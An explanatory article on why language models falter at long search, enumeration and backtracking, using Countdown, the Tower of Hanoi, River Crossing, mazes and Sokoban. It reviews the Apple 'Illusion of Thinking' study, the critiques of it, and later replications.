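# Why language models struggle with long search, enumeration and backtracking

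## What do search, enumeration and backtracking ask of a language model?

A search problem is solved by trying possibilities, such as routes through a maze, numbers in a Sudoku grid or timetables that might avoid clashes. Backtracking means returning to an earlier point after a choice fails and choosing differently. Enumeration means listing every item that meets a condition exactly once. Ordinary computer programs have done all of this exactly for decades. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and have been less dependable at these tasks. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) found that leading models of the time could look competent on small problems but get sharply worse as the problems grew. Each step is often no harder than subtracting one number from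 another, so the difficulty may come from the number of steps and the record-keeping between them.

### One game, worked through

The numbers game from the television show *Countdown* has become a common test. On the show, contestants combine six numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a random target between 101 and 999, or get as close as they can (Alliot, 2015, *(The Final) Countdown*). Researchers often use a smaller version. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) uses one in which the player gets four numbers, must use each exactly once and must hit the target exactly.

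In one of their games, the goal is to make 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22. A solver might begin with 96 − 78 = 18. The 18 replaces 96 and 78, leaving 11, 22 and 18. If the next move is 22 − 11 = 11, the solver is stuck with 18 and 11, because their sum is 29, their difference is 7, their product is 198, and 11 does not divide 18 evenly. The solver has to undo the second move and return to 11, 22 and 18. Trying 18 − 11 = 7 also fails, because no operation on 22 and 7 gives 16. Trying 22 ÷ 11 = 2 leaves 18 and 2, and 18 − 2 = 16.

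```
96, 11, 78, 22
└─ 96 − 78 = 18  →  11, 22, 18
   ├─ 22 − 11 = 11  →  18, 11    dead end
   ├─ 18 − 11 = 7   →  22, 7     dead end
   └─ 22 ÷ 11 = 2   →  18, 2
      └─ 18 − 2 = 16             target
```

Each set of remaining numbers is a state, a full description of the game at one moment. The search tree contains every possible sequence of moves, branching from the starting state, and the diagram shows a small part of it. The branching factor is the number of moves available at a state, and the depth is the number of moves from the start to a solution, here three. A dead end is a state that is not the target and has no untried moves. The example uses depth-first search, which keeps moving deeper from the latest state and, on reaching a dead end, goes back to the most recent state that still has an untried move.

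The whole tree is small enough to count. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows four operations, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 first moves. Three numbers then remain and form three pairs, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 second moves. The last two numbers form one pair, with 1 × 4 = 4 final moves. Multiplying gives

(6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4) = 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152

possible paths from the start to a single remaining number. The total depends on a convention. This count treats subtraction as one move per pair, whichever number comes first, and division likewise. Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025), in *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, in effect count both orders, so each pair allows six moves and the same game has up to 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 paths.

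The move 22 − 11 = 11 looks fine when the solver makes it, because the arithmetic is correct and the result is a sensible number. But it puts 16 out of reach, and the solver finds this out only by working through the moves that follow. In their version of the game, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (*ChainSearch*, 2026) label every state by whether further moves can still reach the target. The state 11, 22, 18 is live in this sense, but the move turns it into 18, 11, which is lost. A solver that could always tell live states from lost ones would never need to backtrack, because it could avoid moves like this one.

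The same property makes the game hard to answer in one go. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the example of reaching 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97, where the solution is (97 − 40) ÷ (14 − 11). Anyone writing that expression from left to right without scratch work must settle its whole structure before writing the first number.

### Why the cost grows so fast

Each extra step in a search multiplies the number of paths. In the simplest case, which Lu and colleagues use, there are two choices at every step, so the search forms a tree with 2<sup>d</sup> endpoints at depth d. Ten steps give 1,024 endpoints, twenty give about a million and thirty give about a billion. Because this growth is exponential, a computer that runs a thousand times faster gets through only about ten more steps in the same time.

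The number of paths grows even faster in Countdown, because each additional number adds a step and increases the number of possible first steps. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) gives the large number of choices as the reason for using the game to study search. By the counting rule above, five numbers allow 46,080 paths, six allow 2,764,800 and seven allow more than 232 million.

These figures are for a solver that tries everything, but many problems have rules that remove most of the tree. When each choice eliminates many others, depth is a poor guide to difficulty. Qin and colleagues also worked with hard Sudoku boards, where only about 20 of the 81 cells start filled and a solution is some 50 to 60 steps deep. A blind search to that depth would be hopeless, but filling one cell rules out digits in its row, column and block. A program that combined guessing with seven standard elimination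 techniques solved 98% of a collection of three million puzzles.

### Five different jobs

The same puzzle can be quite different tasks depending on the instructions, and people who argue about whether models "can search" often fail to distinguish these tasks.

| Job | In the game above | Must the solver cover the whole tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Executing a known procedure | Carry out a given depth-first search, move by move | Only as far as the procedure goes |
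| Finding one solution | Give any way to make 16 | No, it can stop at the first success |
| Listing all solutions | Give every way to make 16 | Yes, except for branches it can prove empty |
| Showing that none exists | Establish that some other target is out of reach | Yes, with the same exception |
| Checking a given answer | Confirm that 96 − 78, 22 ÷ 11 and 18 − 2 obey the rules and end at 16 | No, three operations are enough |

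The benchmark *LongProc* (2025) uses Countdown for the first of these jobs. It gives the model a depth-first procedure to follow and uses four numbers of at most 50 to keep the arithmetic easy. The procedure stops as soon as it hits the target, so two games of the same size can need traces of very different lengths. *LongProc* therefore sorts its test cases by the length of the required output. Because the model is given the procedure, a failure is evidence about how well it carries out instructions, but little evidence about whether it could devise a search of its own.

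A solver that needs only one solution can skip parts of the tree on a guess, and a wrong guess may do no harm. In a sample trace from Nwadike and colleagues, the target is 425 and the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, not all of which have to be used. The solver computes 6 × 75 = 450, abandons that state at once, goes back and succeeds with 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. The abandoned state could also have led to a solution: 10 × 3 = 30, 50 ÷ 10 = 5, 30 − 5 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. Missing it doesn't matter if one answer is enough, but it does if the task is to find them all. A wrong guess can also make a solver miss the only answer it needed. The depth-first program that Qin and colleagues wrote to generate examples used a rule of thumb to skip branches that looked unpromising. It solved 57% of 500,000 games, and some of its failures came from skipping the branch that held the solution.

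Finding every solution can take far longer than finding one. When Katz and colleagues counted every solution with a fast program, they could finish only games of up to seven numbers within ten hours each. Their depth-first search for a single solution, limited to 30 minutes, solved far larger games. It failed on some games with 7 to 17 numbers but succeeded on bigger ones, probably because large games have so many solutions that a search soon finds one. Size is therefore a good measure of how much work a full count takes, but an unreliable measure of how hard it is to find one solution.

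Showing that no solution exists takes more than failing to find one, though people easily confuse the two. A solver that has tried 1,000 of 1,152 paths without success hasn't ruled out a solution among the remaining 152. Sometimes a general argument can replace the search. For example, adding, subtracting and multiplying even numbers never produces an odd number, so an odd target is impossible with only those operations, however large the search tree is. Without such an argument, the solver has to cover every path. *MathConstraint* (2026), a benchmark of combinatorial problems, tests this ability by mixing solvable and unsolvable problems. Of its 22 problems about coloring a graph with a fixed number of colors, 18 have a solution and 4 have none.

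Checking a solution usually takes far less computation than finding one, and Qin and colleagues call it trivial in both Countdown and Sudoku. But checking is this easy only when the claim is that one particular solution works. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) gives the example of SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. A checker can verify a reported solution by substituting it into the formula, but it needs a proof to verify that no solution exists. A claim to have listed every solution is hard to check for the same reason, since correct entries do not show that the list is complete.

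### Working from text alone

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Given a text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. One token is drawn using these probabilities and added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) write this in *State over Tokens* as S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>), where S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "followed by". Each round allows a limited amount of computation, and only the text passes from one round to the next. Models do store intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute all of these from the text.

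Levy and colleagues compare the arrangement to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can write only one word between losses. Such a person would write down partial results to use later. A model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, serves the same purpose. But a model may do several small calculations in one round and write down only the outcome, so it may have considered a branch that does not appear in the text.

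A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. Countdown suits this method because its answers are easy to score. In experiments on whether practice at backtracking helps, Qin and colleagues rewarded a model only when its answer obeyed the rules and reached the target. Levy and colleagues note that some training methods score only the final answer. Under such training, a model isn't directly rewarded for keeping an orderly record of its search, so it learns to keep one only to the extent that doing so leads to more correct answers.

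A conventional program has its record-keeping built in. For depth-first search it uses a stack, a list of states. It adds the current state when it goes deeper and removes the last one when it goes back. At the first dead end in the worked example, the stack holds three states: the starting numbers; 11, 22, 18; and 18, 11. The program deletes the last entry, which leaves the state it must return to at the end of the list, with every number intact. Many programs also keep a set of visited states. If the solver had started with 22 ÷ 11 = 2 and then taken 96 − 78 = 18, it would have reached 18 and 2 by another route. A program with a visited set detects the repeat with one lookup and does not search below that state twice.

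Each time a language model backtracks without tools, it must find the right earlier state in its own text, among failed branches it cannot erase, copy the numbers without error and work out which moves it has already tried there. The training examples of Qin and colleagues help with this by numbering each state and repeating its numbers after every return, and those of Nwadike and colleagues use an explicit "BACK" step followed by the restored state. Free-form chains of thought may lack these aids. Lu and colleagues name the lack of a stack as a likely cause when models return to the wrong state, and the lack of a visited set as a likely cause when they try the same thing again. They inferred these causes from errors in the text and did not test them by looking inside the models.

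A search must also fit within the model's token budget, which is the limit on how much text it may produce for one request. The chain of thought counts toward this limit. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, describes Claude as trying approaches and abandoning "paths that do not hold up" before it answers, and Anthropic bills for those tokens along with the rest. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same figure for that model. OpenAI warns developers that a model can reach its limit while still reasoning and return no visible answer.

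A full search can quickly exceed this limit. Assuming only 20 tokens per path, writing out all 1,152 paths of a four-number game takes about 23,000 tokens, well within the limit. The 46,080 paths of a five-number game take about 920,000 tokens, roughly seven times the limit. Skipping repeated states and sharing early moves between paths would shorten the text, but adding a sixth number multiplies the number of paths by 60. By contrast, a depth-first program searching the five-number game never needs more than five states on its stack at once.

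## Does reasoning collapse on large puzzles, or was the test at fault?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested how far reasoning models can carry exact, step-by-step work. They gave the models four puzzles that can be enlarged piece by piece without changing the rules. The models solved the small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. The researchers suggested that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics answered the same month that the test itself had caused much of the failure. In November 2025 the Apple team revised the paper, dropped some of the cases and added a reply.

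### The four puzzles

The team used puzzles because scores on mathematics tests were hard to interpret. People did better on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, while models did worse, possibly because their training data included the 2024 problems. With a puzzle, researchers can set the size and check every move with a simulator.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Checker Jumping starts with red checkers on the left of a row, blue ones on the right and one empty space between them. The player swaps the two colors by sliding a checker into the space or jumping it over a single checker of the other color, never moving backward. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat,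 and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks and can move only the top block of a stack.

| Puzzle | What grows | Moves in the shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | n disks | 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | n checkers of each color | (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 | About 4 of each color (24 moves) |
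| River Crossing | n actor–agent pairs | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | n blocks | Roughly proportional to n | About 30 blocks |

The team gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Most comparisons used two pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model built on the same base: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model, but only for accuracy. No model had tools. An attempt succeeded if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

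### What happened as the puzzles grew

Shojaee and colleagues found that on small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds failed completely, so a long chain of thought delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The pattern persisted when each reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart got the same total number of tokens, and a puzzle counted as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeded.

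More surprisingly, the chains of thought grew longer with puzzle size until accuracy was close to collapse, then became shorter, although the models were well below their token limit. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers interpreted the drop as a limit on how far these models can scale up their effort.

They also extracted every candidate solution from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and checked each one in the simulator. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. In one trace for the Tower of Hanoi with two disks, it reached the three-move solution and then went over it six more times. On medium puzzles, correct solutions tended to come late, after wrong ones, and on the largest puzzles there were none.

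Failures also came at very different points in different puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, and with 10 disks it often made its first error around move 100. Yet it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and made its first error as early as move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the model may have seen little of it in training. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, training data still affected the results, even though they chose puzzles to avoid that.

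The result that drew the most attention came from a second version of the Tower of Hanoi test, in which the prompt included a complete recursive procedure: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, then move the rest on top of it. The researchers expected this to help, because following a procedure should take less work than finding one. But accuracy barely changed, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

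### Did the models run out of room?

*A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argues from these results that if a billion-dollar system cannot solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon solved with AI in 1957, models like Claude and o3 have little chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). It concedes that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, by contrast, argues that the Apple team passed over mundane explanations in favor of the grander hypothesis they were testing.

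One mundane explanation for the collapse is that the answers were too long to write out. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write. Eight disks then need only about 2,600 tokens, but each extra disk doubles the total. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, which is more than the models' limit of 64,000, so they were certain to fail at 13 disks or more. The Apple team has since removed all cases above 12 disks.

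This does not explain a collapse at eight disks. In an early version of the comment, Lawsen explained it by assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust the budget at six or seven disks. After readers pointed out that models do not do this, Lawsen corrected the estimate and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen then argued that the models end their answers themselves rather than running out of budget. In someone else's rerun of the puzzle, a model had ended its answer with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

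Shojaee and colleagues base their reply on where the first wrong move occurs. If a model could solve the puzzle but stopped before listing every move, the moves it did list would be correct. But the lists typically contained an error within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves for 10 disks, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 for eight. At 10 tokens per move, an error at move 100 comes about 1,000 tokens into the answer. Some responses may well have stopped early, but that does not explain illegal moves so near the start.

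Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council tested the same objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by shortening each response. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 3 to 10 disks, running 10 trials per size. They asked for a fixed number of moves at a time and updated the position before each new request. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

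The number of tokens per request also rose with difficulty and then dropped once the puzzle was too hard for the model, much as in the Apple study. Since each request called for only a few moves, a tendency to avoid writing long lists cannot fully explain the drop. One weakness of the design is that the model had to work out the right continuation from a half-finished position, which may be harder than continuing a pattern it has just written down.

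In a second arrangement, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns proposing moves and shared a record of the game. This did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without finishing, failing to use the record to avoid repeats. Token use stayed high throughout.

Randomness in the choice of tokens might also explain the collapse, since a long answer gives many chances for an unlucky draw. For the revision, the Apple team ran DeepSeek-R1 with this randomness switched off, so that it always took the most probable token. The model then collapsed at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas with random draws it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk attempts and collapsed at nine.

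The researchers conclude that sampling is not the main cause, and for the Tower of Hanoi that seems right. They also say that failures come at roughly the same points in every puzzle, which is harder to accept because in Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks without random sampling and at 30 with it. The experiment also does not rule out the build-up of small errors over many steps, because a model's most probable token can still be wrong.

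### The crossings that could not be made

The first version of the Apple study mistakenly included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three people, yet the study scored every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, a boat for two people can get at most three pairs across the river, a boat for three can get at most five across, and a boat for four or more can get any number across.

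In the revision, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the cases with fewer than six pairs. They argue that their finding stands because most models had already failed at three pairs, which can be solved. They are right about the original data, where accuracy was already at or near zero before the unsolvable cases.

Three pairs was not a real barrier for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, with 2 to 100 pairs and boats for two, three or four people, and ran each case 10 times. The model had little trouble with the two-person boat, the setting in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with three pairs. It also reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which take nearly 200 crossings. Its results were worst, and its chains of thought longest, when the boat held three people and there were four or, especially, five pairs.

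The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model only needed to find one short pattern and repeat it. In a boat that holds four, two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no rule is broken, and the solution takes 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings. The Apple team similarly says that a boat for four changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it a poorer test of planning.

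The repeated experiment still bears on the dispute, because it shows a reasoning model from 2025 producing almost 200 correct moves in a row. Length alone therefore does not explain the model's failures. The five-pair case is far shorter but has few valid solutions, and a single careless crossing can rule them all out.

### Is a long solution a hard one?

The Apple study measures difficulty by the number of moves in the solution. Lawsen objects that this confuses the labor of writing out a solution with the difficulty of finding it. The Tower of Hanoi takes a great many moves but almost no thought at each one. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always going around the pegs in the same direction. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that uses another disk. A player who follows these rules never has to look ahead or backtrack.

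River Crossing has no such rhythm when the boat is small. Here is one solution for three pairs and a boat for two, with agents as capital letters and actors as small ones:

```
 1   a1 a2  →          7   A1 A2  →
 2   a1     ←          8   a3     ←
 3   a1 a3  →          9   a1 a2  →
 4   a1     ←         10   A3     ←
 5   A2 A3  →         11   A3 a3  →
 6   A2 a2  ←
```

At move 6, a whole pair returns to the starting side, which reduces the number of people across from four to two. A solver that always prefers to have more people on the far bank will avoid this move and get stuck. The solver must also check both banks and the boat at each crossing. In a trace that Shojaee and colleagues print for just two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected several legal positions as violations and then accepted a plan that left an actor with the rival agent. That plan had only five moves, so its length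 did not cause the error.

The Apple team largely accepts the point. Accuracy fell as solutions got longer within a single puzzle, but not across puzzles. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi cases that needed around 100 moves, yet consistently failed River Crossing cases that needed around 10. The researchers now say that they use size mainly to track a model's performance within one puzzle, not to compare puzzles. They add that River Crossing with three pairs has far fewer possible solutions than the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, so ranking the puzzles by that measure also gives the wrong order of difficulty.

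Which puzzles are hardest depends heavily on the model solving them. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes small, older language models trained on the same four puzzles. They learned only Blocks World, where the best one solved 97% of validation puzzles and 81% of larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, they solved only the one-disk version, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet got further in that puzzle than in any of the others before its first error. The small models are far too weak for their results to reveal anything about the limits of current systems.

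Lawsen raises a related problem with Blocks World. The prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", although the checker accepted any valid solution. Finding a reasonably short solution is quick with the right method, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. A model that took the instruction literally may have attempted a much harder task. The prompt printed in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves. However, in one of the printed Tower of Hanoi traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet quotes a request for the minimum, so at least some runs used the older wording.

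### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked the models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas a written list would have needed 32,767 moves. Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for firm statistics, but the result is easy to believe because the function is only a few lines long and appears in many programming courses.

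Shojaee and colleagues reply that because the programs are so common, a model that writes one may only be recalling it. They wanted to study how a model works through a problem, and they compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it for them.

The two sides disagree more about the word "reasoning" than about what the models can do. Both accept that the models knew the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi but could not carry it out themselves for hundreds of moves. As defined earlier for Countdown, this is a failure of execution, which requires no search. The Lua test shows that models can fail this way even when they know the method, but not that they could execute it themselves, since a computer does that part.

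This also helps explain why supplying the procedure did not improve results. If a model already knows the recursive method, printing it in the prompt adds nothing. The Apple team anticipated this objection and repeated the experiment with the less familiar Checker Jumping, again without meaningful improvement. But the procedure supplied for Checker Jumping is a backtracking search, so a model that follows it faithfully has to explore many failed branches and keep track of them all. That is much more work than writing out a known 24-move solution, because the model still has to find the moves. The second experiment therefore does not separate execution from search as cleanly as the first.

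### What newer models do

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), of Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, gave models better instructions. For Checker Jumping, they described the losing positions and told the model that any legal move that avoids them is correct, which removes the need to backtrack. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the optimal strategy. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both on a low reasoning setting, and two Chinese reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

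They compared three ways of getting a full solution: one long response, repeated restarts from the latest position, and a separate request for each move. Separate requests generally worked best, though GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the larger puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had found little benefit from solving the Tower of Hanoi in parts. The supplied strategy may explain the difference, since a model given the rule for the next move doesn't have to work out how to continue from a half-finished position.

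When the task was split up this way, o4-mini had at most an 8% chance of error on any one move in the Tower of Hanoi, up to 12 disks. That is still far too high to get through the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require unless something catches the mistakes, but it suggests that the difficulty comes from errors adding up over many moves rather than from a sudden loss of ability at eight disks.

In Checker Jumping, the models made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time, mostly because they miscopied the row. When the row contained a long run of identical letters, o4-mini tended to drop one and GPT-5.2 tended to add one, so the new row had the wrong length. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, but did not try it. If they are right, part of the collapse in Checker Jumping comes from how the puzzle is written.

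Their remedy has the model predict several moves ahead from neighboring positions and settle disagreements between the predictions by vote. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of games with 13 checkers of each color, which take 195 moves. GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 of each color, or 323 moves, using about 43.5 million tokens per solution. The Apple study had reported collapse at around 24 moves, but the results are not directly comparable because these models had the strategy in the prompt and an outside program to divide up the work.

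*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader rerun without either of those aids. Six models were given nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing, at up to six levels of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also in the Apple study, typically broke down between levels 1 and 3 on the more demanding puzzles. GPT-5 Pro lasted until level 5 or 6 on most puzzles and solved about 80% of all cases, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved over 70%.

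The sharp drop remained, however. In Checker Jumping, every model had failed by level 5 or 6. In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 got through level 4; GPT-5 Pro, the best model overall, did not. In River Crossing, only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview were stable beyond the easiest cases.

The earlier objection about output length applies to some of these results. Utsho and colleagues chose token budgets large enough to avoid cutting off answers at the lower levels and did not raise them for the higher ones. They also count an incomplete or unreadable response as a collapse, so a model that ran out of tokens would be counted the same as one whose reasoning failed. They report results by level, not by number of disks, so their thresholds can't be compared directly with Apple's.

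The original thresholds no longer hold for newer models. Within months, Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve River Crossing with three pairs, and GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview do much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same test. The models that Utsho and colleagues tried still collapsed at some larger size. None of these reruns includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so they cannot show where those models fail. Output limits also restrict what such a test can measure. At 10 tokens per move, a 14-disk Tower of Hanoi solution needs about 164,000 tokens, more than Claude Fable 5.2 can produce in one response, so a failure at that size would again reflect the output limit.

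### What survives of the claim

The narrow finding still holds. Reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, could not reliably write out a few hundred moves that depended on one another, and they made mistakes long before reaching their token limit. The Spanish replication found the same with a different model. It also found that reasoning became shorter near the puzzle size at which the model broke down, though neither team tested an explanation for this. The claim about three regimes still rests on two pairs of models from 2025, because none of the reruns repeated the comparison between reasoning models and matched ordinary models.

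The evidence for a fundamental barrier is much weaker. The breaking point moved with each generation of models, and much of the difficulty in Checker Jumping came from miscounting letters. The suddenness of the collapse is also poor evidence about its cause. If every step has the same small chance of error, success falls sharply as solutions get longer, whatever process produces the steps. This follows from Utsho and colleagues' own formula, yet they assume that genuine reasoning should decline gradually and that an abrupt drop points to pattern matching.

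Later successes in mathematics have challenged the broader reading of the Apple results. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus contrasts those results with later successes, including a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model that solved a famous open problem in one attempt in May 2026. Pavlus considers the science of what these models are doing far from settled. The two kinds of result are compatible, because a proof rarely requires anyone to write out a thousand dependent moves without a mistake. Failure at the Tower of Hanoi was therefore a poor guide to whether such models could do research mathematics, and they may still be unable to execute a long procedure by hand.

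## Which kind of difficulty defeats models in controlled tests?

Making a puzzle bigger usually makes it harder in several ways at once. The solution gets longer, and the solver faces more choices and must read more text without error. The Apple study mainly varied puzzle size, so its results could not show which of these changes caused the failures. Other researchers try to change one at a time.

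An early answer was that models fail when there are too many combinations. ZebraLogic, a 2025 benchmark by Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, uses logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, who keeps which pet and so on. With n houses and m attributes, there are (n!)<sup>m</sup> ways to fill in the grid, where n! is the number of ways to order n things. Three houses with three attributes allow 6<sup>3</sup> = 216 arrangements, and five houses with five attributes allow 120<sup>5</sup>, or about 25 billion. ZebraLogic rated its puzzles by how many contradictions a conventional solver ran into. According to *MathConstraint*, it found that accuracy collapsed sharply as the puzzles grew.

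Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) object in *seqBench* that this growth makes the cause of failure unclear. A model may fail a large logic grid because it cannot reason reliably through many steps, or because there are too many combinations to work through in text. They designed a test meant to keep the search small while making the solution long.

### Long routes through a maze

In their puzzles, Bob is in one room of a grid and must reach Alice in another. The prompt lists in plain sentences which rooms connect, which doors are locked, and where to find the key to each one. The model must write out every action, including picking up keys and unlocking doors. The maze has no loops, so exactly one route joins any two rooms. The researchers build each puzzle backward from Alice's room, placing a key and then locking a door between that key and the goal, so every puzzle has a solution.

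This setup allows control over three variables: depth, counted in actions; the number of locked doors on the route, from 0 to 7, which determines how many keys Bob must fetch; and the noise ratio, which is the ratio of distracting to useful facts in the prompt.

To test depth, they used mazes of 40 × 40 rooms with two keys and no distracting facts. They drew 40 mazes for each solution length and ran each maze five times. A run succeeded only if the model's actions matched the shortest solution exactly. Success fell roughly exponentially with length, and the researchers fitted the curve

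P(L) = e<sup>−L/L₀</sup>

where L is the number of actions and L₀ is the length at which success drops to about 37%. Among the eight models in the main comparison, all from 2025 or earlier, L₀ ranged from 1.6 for Llama 3.2 3B to 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On this curve, Gemini 2.5 Flash solves half the mazes at about 59 actions. The researchers later added GPT-5, released in August 2025, and reported the same pattern of decline.

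The curve is only a rough fit. It predicts a 56% success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash at 50 actions, but in another experiment with the same settings, the model solved more than 70% of mazes with 40 to 60 actions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was also more likely to go wrong at early steps when the whole route was longer. If every action carried the same risk, an error at step 5 would be equally likely in a 20-action maze and an 80-action one. Ramezanali and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the full problem affects the model's reasoning from the start. But a reasoning model works out a route before writing its answer, so a wrong action at step 5 of the answer could instead come from a mistake anywhere in that earlier work.

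The researchers then kept the length between 40 and 60 actions and raised the number of locked doors from 0 to 5, and every model did worse. The researchers call the detours to fetch keys backtracking, but the word meant something different in Countdown. Here, Bob may walk back through rooms he has already visited, but he now carries a key, so he is in a new state and none of his choices has failed. The experiment tests whether a model's plan includes fetching each required key before Bob needs it. Models often left this step out. As routes got longer, most of the actions Llama 4 Maverick listed were still correct, but it omitted more and more of the necessary ones.

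Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from over 70% to about 20% when the prompt contained as many distracting facts as useful ones, although its output did not get longer. Shuffling the facts made almost no difference. The effect of the distracting facts is hard to interpret because they can include connections that do not exist. If the prompt states such a connection as fact, a model that uses it has not reasoned badly. A false connection also gives the model another path to consider.

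The search is also larger than the researchers intended. A loop-free maze of 1,600 rooms has 1,599 connections, most of them off the route. At a junction, a solver cannot tell which way leads to Alice without following the branches or tracing the route back from the goal. Longer routes tend to pass more junctions, so depth and the amount of search still rise together.

### A corridor with nothing to decide

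Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, removed the junctions. Their test uses Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back. They reduced it to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. In a corridor of ten squares, with `@` for the player, `$` for the box and a dot for the goal, the puzzle looks like this:

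```
############
#@   $    .#
############
```

The answer is "right" eight times. The researchers used corridors of 5 to 100 squares in four orientations and ran each one eight times. They tested DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5-mini, all released in 2025, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. (The description of the method names GPT-5, but the results are for GPT-5-mini.)

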